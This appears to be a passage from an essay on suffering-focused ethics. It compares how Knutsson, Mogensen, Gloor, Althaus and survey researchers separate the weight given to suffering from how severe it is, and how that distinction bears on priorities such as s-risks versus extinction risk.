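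Knutsson replies that one can think some suffering is worse than any number of milder pains without calling it "infinitely worse". The boundary between the two also need not be sharp, just as no single hair separates being bald from not being bald. Vinding adds that Ord assumes we can represent value with real numbers and add them up, which people with lexical views can deny.

In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) derives a lexical threshold view from premises that many people find plausible. He needs a ranking of lives from worst to best, with a zero level above which lives are worth living, but he doesn't need units. One of his two main premises is that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living. The other is that whatever good lives we add to a population, also adding enough bad lives makes the outcome worse, even if the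 bad lives are only slightly bad. He also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that these rankings are transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice don't change the ranking.

If one tortured life were no worse than 1,000 slightly bad lives, then two would be no worse than 2,000, three no worse than 3,000, and so on. That would contradict the premise that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. The same reasoning works for any number in place of 1,000, so a single tortured life must be worse than any number of slightly bad lives. However many excellent lives there are, enough slightly bad lives would outweigh them. One tortured life is worse than all those slightly bad lives, so it also outweighs any number of excellent lives.

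Mogensen doesn't claim that we should accept this conclusion. He thinks its biggest problem is that it appears to support human extinction, because the future will almost certainly contain some tortured lives. The problem would be less serious if the threshold were so low that we couldn't be sure anyone would ever live such a life. The conclusion is only about which populations are better, so it doesn't by itself imply that we should bring about extinction.

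One could instead reject the premise that enough slightly bad lives can outweigh any number of good ones. Mogensen discusses a theory that represents each life with two numbers. Roughly, the first measures what is deep and important, such as autonomy or meaning, and the second measures more trivial goods and bads. We add up each number across people and compare the second totals only if the first totals are equal. If an excellent life is (1, 0) and a slightly bad one is (0, −1), no number of slightly bad lives can outweigh the excellent one.

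When well-being is represented by two numbers, it matters again where we place particular lives. If a tortured life is (−1, 0), one excellent life at (1, 0) balances it. But someone who thinks that happiness never counts towards the first number might put the excellent life at (0, 100), and then no number of excellent lives could balance the tortured one. People who disagree about this placement would still be adding up well-being in the same way, with no extra weight for suffering.

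## When is a view or a priority suffering-focused?

People who want to influence the far future have to judge whether whole futures would be good or bad, though Knutsson doubts that they do this by counting units of happiness and suffering. These judgements affect what people work on, especially how much effort they put into preventing human extinction compared with preventing futures with enormous suffering.

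### Risks of astronomical suffering

In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Lukas Gloor (2018) defines suffering risks, or s-risks, as risks of events that would cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts. By "significant" he means significant relative to expected future suffering. The definition compares suffering only with other suffering, so it doesn't need a common scale for suffering and happiness.

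Gloor imagines that in 10% of possible futures, today's world continues indefinitely, with suffering only on Earth. In another 10%, beings from Earth colonise space and create astronomical suffering and little happiness. If each of these disasters contains a million times as much suffering as an Earth-bound future, making the disasters one percentage point less likely would prevent about 100,000 times as much expected suffering as turning every Earth-bound future into a paradise.

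But an s-risk can also affect a future that is mostly happy. In another of Gloor's examples, 99% of an astronomically large population are very well off and 1% suffer greatly. Suppose one person thinks 20 of the good lives would make up for one of the bad lives, and another thinks it would take 500. Measured in good lives, the value of the future per 100 beings is 99 − 20 = +79 for the first person and 99 − 500 = −401 for the second. Gloor points out that virtually all value systems would favour fixing whatever makes the 1% suffer, if this were possible without losing the 99%. The two people disagree about whether the future is worth having if it isn't possible.

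One could say that the person who asks for 500 good lives gives suffering more weight. She could reply that she gives it the same weight, and that the 1% suffer far more severely than the other person thinks.

### Althaus's two ratios

David Althaus has worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which tries to reduce s-risks. His *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* (2018) defines two ratios to separate people's values from their expectations. Someone's N-ratio is how many times more important she thinks it is to reduce bads than to increase goods. Her E-ratio is how many times more good than bad she expects the future to contain. For utilitarians, the goods are happiness and the bads are suffering.

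The more someone's E-ratio exceeds her N-ratio, the better she expects the future to be, and the more reason she has to reduce the risk of extinction. As her N-ratio rises further above her E-ratio, she has more reason to reduce s-risks or improve the future in other ways that don't affect the risk of extinction. Althaus calls this reasoning simplistic because people should also consider how tractable and neglected each problem is, what they are good at, and whether they can cooperate with people who have other values.

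Althaus cites Knutsson's essay twice. In a footnote, he says people have called views with an N-ratio above 1 "negative-leaning", but that the distinction between negative and traditional consequentialism is "non-obvious". In an appendix, he says there are probably no objective units of happiness or suffering, so it can be misleading to state an N-ratio without saying which goods and bads it compares.

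Althaus doesn't apply this point to his rule for setting priorities, but it has a consequence there. Suppose someone has an N-ratio of 100 and an E-ratio of 1,000. For each unit of suffering she expects 1,000 units of happiness, so the future is worth 1,000 − 100 × 1 = 900. Now suppose she decides that suffering deserves no extra weight, but that there is 100 times as much of it as she used to say. Her N-ratio falls to 1 and her E-ratio to 10, and the future is worth 1,000 − 100 = 900, as before. Her E-ratio is still ten times her N-ratio, so she has as much reason as before to reduce the risk of extinction. She also expects exactly the same events. But people who called her negative-leaning would now say that she has a symmetrical view and is less optimistic about the future. (This works for any finite N-ratio, but not if she thinks no amount of happiness could outweigh certain suffering.)

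The change of label could affect how others respond to her. Althaus says that an unusually high or low E-ratio is a reason for concern, because it could mean that someone is biased or has ignored other people's judgement. He is less sure that people with unusual N-ratios should move towards others' views, since N-ratios concern values. So whether she should worry about being an outlier would depend on which of two equivalent descriptions she chose.

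Althaus recognises that both ratios depend on what someone counts as good and bad. He imagines a utilitarian with an E-ratio of 1,000:1 and an AI that wants more paperclips and fewer spam emails, with an E-ratio of 1:10, who might expect the same future. But because humans share many values, he thinks that when one person's E-ratio is much lower than another's, they probably disagree about how the future will unfold. If Knutsson is right, two such people might instead value the same things and predict the same future, but disagree about how severe the suffering in it would be.

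Althaus's method for estimating N-ratios suggests a partial solution. He would ask people to imagine a new world in which 100 people suffer extremely and X people live in a utopia, and to give the smallest X for which they would create it. Someone who answers 10,000 wants at least 100 utopian lives for each life of extreme suffering. If she expects the future to contain 1,000 utopian lives for each life of extreme suffering, she can compare that prediction with the 100 her values require, without deciding how many units of happiness or suffering any life contains.

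But this gives her a ratio for only one pair of lives. Althaus describes Anna, who would accept a minute of torture only for many years of a flourishing life, but would accept a week of depression for one flourishing hour. If "many years" means ten, she requires more than five million good minutes for one minute of torture, but accepts 168 hours of depression for a single good hour. She therefore has no general N-ratio, and to evaluate a future with many kinds of good and bad lives, she would need a ratio for each pair.

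Althaus suggests testing whether general N-ratios exist by giving a few hundred people thirty such dilemmas and ranking their answers to each one. If the same people keep asking for more happiness than others do, they have a general tendency we can describe without a unit. This is close to Knutsson's comparative use of "negative". The rankings would show who is more negative than whom, but not whether people differ about weight or severity.

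### Negative utilitarians and pessimists

Ord draws a similar line between values and expectations. He distinguishes weak negative utilitarians from classical utilitarians who focus on suffering in practice, and divides the latter in two. Strong "practically-negative" utilitarians believe that suffering outweighs happiness in all or most human lives. Weak ones believe only that relieving suffering is more effective than promoting happiness in many common cases. Ord argues against the strong version, but finds the weak one perfectly reasonable and thinks almost all classical utilitarians would accept it.

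Suppose Ord thinks an ordinary life contains 60 units of happiness and 40 of suffering. A weak negative utilitarian who accepts these numbers and gives suffering triple weight values the life at 60 − 120 = −60. A strong practically-negative utilitarian who thinks the life contains 120 units of suffering also values it at −60. Ord calls the second utilitarian's belief empirical, but if nobody can measure suffering without a value judgement, that belief is at least partly a judgement about how bad the suffering is. We couldn't use new evidence about how often people are ill or lonely to tell which of the two views someone holds, because people with either view would revise their totals in the same way.

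Ord objects to them differently, though. His main objection to weak negative utilitarians is that they must oppose some trades that benefit everyone. This doesn't apply to the strong practically-negative utilitarian, who counts happiness and suffering equally and thinks the life is bad for the person living it. He objects instead that her view has implausible implications, such as that it would be good, other things being equal, if one's mother died. He says that weak negative utilitarians also tend to believe that human lives are bad on average, in which case they face both objections. Someone who doesn't separate weight from magnitude could face either objection or both, depending on how Ord describes her.

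Weak practically-negative utilitarianism is less vulnerable to this problem because it can rest on differences in cost. If a few dollars can cure a painful disease and nothing that cheap makes healthy people much happier, people with very different exchange rates between suffering and happiness will all prioritize curing the disease.

### Classifying views by what they recommend

Gloor classifies moral views by their practical recommendations. A view is downside-focused if, given what we know about the world, it mainly recommends making bad things less likely. Upside-focused views give great importance to bringing about very good futures, such as ones where vast numbers of people flourish. A view also counts as upside-focused if it treats good and bad things equally but good things are easier to bring about than bad things are to prevent. By the same reasoning, traditional utilitarianism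 would be downside-focused if people could do little to create happiness but a lot to prevent suffering.

Many kinds of view can therefore be downside-focused. Gloor's list includes prioritarianism, egalitarianism about welfare, and theories on which preventing rights violations is central. But many weak negative views may not qualify. Gloor estimates that a "negative-leaning" view is downside-focused if it makes reducing extreme suffering perhaps 100 or 1,000 times more important than creating the best possible happiness. At lower ratios, he thinks the priority is less clear and often depends on the view's other details. A utilitarian who gives suffering triple weight is negative by Knutsson's 2016 definition, but could have the same priorities as a traditional utilitarian.

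Gloor gives these numbers in a footnote and adds that there doesn't appear to be a single correct way to measure happiness and suffering, so anyone who uses such a ratio must say what they are comparing. This is very close to Knutsson's point, but Gloor doesn't name him there or list the essay among his references.

Gloor thinks the most relevant comparison for the long-term future is between the best possible happiness and the worst possible suffering, which presumably nobody has experienced. Many people feel that human suffering can be much stronger than human happiness. One explanation is that evolution selected more strongly against animals giving themselves unlimited pleasure than against animals torturing themselves. If so, future technology might make much greater happiness possible. Others think that happiness and suffering differ in their nature, and that creating happiness will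 never be as urgent as preventing extreme suffering. So people who agree about today's experiences could still disagree about the future, either because they predict different states of mind or because they value the same ones differently.

Gloor illustrates his classification by asking how far apart several futures are in value. Suppose someone gives today's world, continued indefinitely, a value of 0, an astronomical paradise +100 and astronomical suffering −300. Shifting one percentage point of probability from astronomical suffering to today's world is worth 3 to her, and shifting one from today's world to paradise is worth 1. If both changes are equally easy, she should try to prevent astronomical suffering. If the same effort could make paradise four percentage points more likely, that would be worth 4 and she should do that instead.

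Gloor's classification doesn't require her to say whether −300 reflects the severity of the suffering or its weight. But the problem of telling these apart can return when people say they disagree about how good the future will be. Gloor estimates that a future with nearly as much happiness as possible is about 40 times less likely than the many futures in which space colonisation produces far less. Two people could accept this estimate and agree on every other probability, but still disagree about whether the future is good in expectation because they assign different values to the same futures.

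We can infer even less about how someone weighs suffering from their priorities than from their views. As of August 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk states on its *About us* page that its primary ethical focus is reducing involuntary suffering and that it works on worst-case risks from advanced AI. In the organisation's *2025 Plans*, Mia Taylor and Tristan Cook (2025) describe research on when and how interventions "robustly reduce s-risk". In *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, Cook (2025) says that the organisation mainly studies how to reduce conflict and promote cooperation in interactions involving powerful AI systems. These statements identify outcomes to prevent, but not how much happiness would make up for them. A traditional utilitarian could do the same work because she thought others had neglected it.

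### What a survey ratio measures

Althaus later helped run surveys of the kind he had proposed. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked 474 Americans about a world of 1,000 people. In one version, everyone was either extremely happy, with feelings similar to falling in love, or extremely unhappy, with feelings similar to being tortured. Participants said what percentage of people would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed than not. In the other version, each person was happy some of the time and unhappy the rest, and participants said what percentage of the time would have to be happy. The average answer in both versions was about 75%, or three parts happiness to one part suffering.

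The researchers recognise that this result could mean either that participants gave suffering more weight or that they thought torture involves more suffering than falling in love involves happiness. In the second case, the participants could all have been strict classical utilitarians.

In a second experiment, Caviola and colleagues gave 356 participants a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss imaginable, with very mild feelings at −1 and +1. Different groups considered extreme or mild happiness together with extreme or mild suffering. On average, participants wanted 72% of people to be happy when both feelings were extreme and 65% when both were mild.

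The other two groups' answers suggest that participants weren't adding up units on this scale, because no single weight for suffering fits both answers. If "mild" means 1 and "extreme" means 100, a classical utilitarian would want just 1% of people to be happy when the happiness is extreme and the suffering mild, since 1 × 100 − 99 × 1 = +1. Participants wanted 62%, as if a unit of suffering counted about 160 times as much as a unit of happiness. When the happiness was mild and the suffering extreme, a classical utilitarian would want more than 99% to be happy. Participants wanted only 82%, as if a unit of suffering counted about a twentieth as much as a unit of happiness.

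A third experiment, with 278 participants, tried to separate the weight people give suffering from how intense they perceive it to be. The researchers described mild happiness and suffering as exactly equally intense, and excluded four people who didn't accept this. The average answer fell to about 61%, or roughly 1.5 to 1, and the most common answer was 51%. About 37% of participants said that 50% or 51% was enough, compared with about 20% of those who considered mild feelings in the second experiment. The researchers conclude that people's answers partly reflect giving suffering more weight, and may also partly reflect perceiving it as more intense.

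However, the instructions explained equal intensity partly through a value judgement, namely that the people in this world would consider an hour of each feeling, taken together, neither good nor bad. Participants who asked for more than a slight majority of happiness therefore disagreed with those people about whether a life with only slightly more happiness than suffering, or a world of such lives, was good overall. This is evidence that many respondents give suffering extra weight even when the person herself judges it to be no worse than the happiness is good. It doesn't show that they can compare intensities without a value judgement.

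If respondents' values affect how intense they think a feeling is, the three-to-one ratio is an exchange rate between torture and falling in love that combines weight and magnitude. That may be enough for setting priorities, but describing the feelings differently could produce a very different number. In a pilot study by other researchers, which Caviola and colleagues discuss, 14 people considered pressing a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person some minutes of similarly intense pleasure. The lowest number of minutes anyone would accept was 800. However, the researchers asked what people would do, not which outcome is better.

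Changing the question can also remove the asymmetry. Caviola and colleagues asked 157 other participants to imagine adding one person to a world of a million people whose lives were neutral. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant no change, they rated the world at 5.06 with an extremely happy person added and 3.08 with an extremely unhappy one. The improvement of 1.06 and the worsening of 0.92 did not differ significantly.

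*Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies the asymmetry to the World Happiness Report, in which people evaluate their own lives, and finds that the world's total becomes negative. This could count the same judgement twice, because the three-to-one ratio may partly reflect how severe respondents think torture is, and people have already judged the severity of their own suffering when they rate their lives. The third experiment's ratio of 1.5 to 1 is more suitable because it starts from people's own evaluations. If 65 people rate their lives at +1 and 35 at −1, the total is 65 − 105 = −40 with the three-to-one ratio and 65 − 52.5 = +12.5 with the 1.5-to-1 ratio.

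### Knutsson's later usage

In their introduction to suffering-focused ethics, Knutsson and Vinding define weak negative views without mentioning units or weights, so their definition can include people who don't believe in measurable amounts of happiness and suffering. They note that others might prefer to call such views "negative-leaning", "partially asymmetric" or "partially suffering-focused", though "asymmetric" may be inaccurate for some of these people.

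In *My moral view* (2023), Knutsson says that nothing has positive value in itself, that there are no positive experiences, and that an empty world is the best possible world. He still wants to make people happier, which he thinks means reducing problems such as boredom, loneliness and discomfort. His view is neither weak negative nor non-negative, the two kinds of view he compared in 2016. Both of those allow happiness to make the world better, and they disagree about when it makes up for suffering. On his view it never does, so he would have no exchange rate to give in Althaus's survey.

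Knutsson isn't a strong negative utilitarian either. He thinks humiliation, ruined lives and ignoring harm are also bad in themselves, though reducing extreme suffering matters much more. He doesn't accept any overarching moral theory, and he thinks an act that produces the best outcome can still be wrong, for example if it is deceitful. He prefers to say one thing is better or worse than another, rather than call things good or bad. He calls his view suffering-focused because it emphasises reducing suffering, and says its main practical recommendations don't depend on his claim that nothing has positive value.
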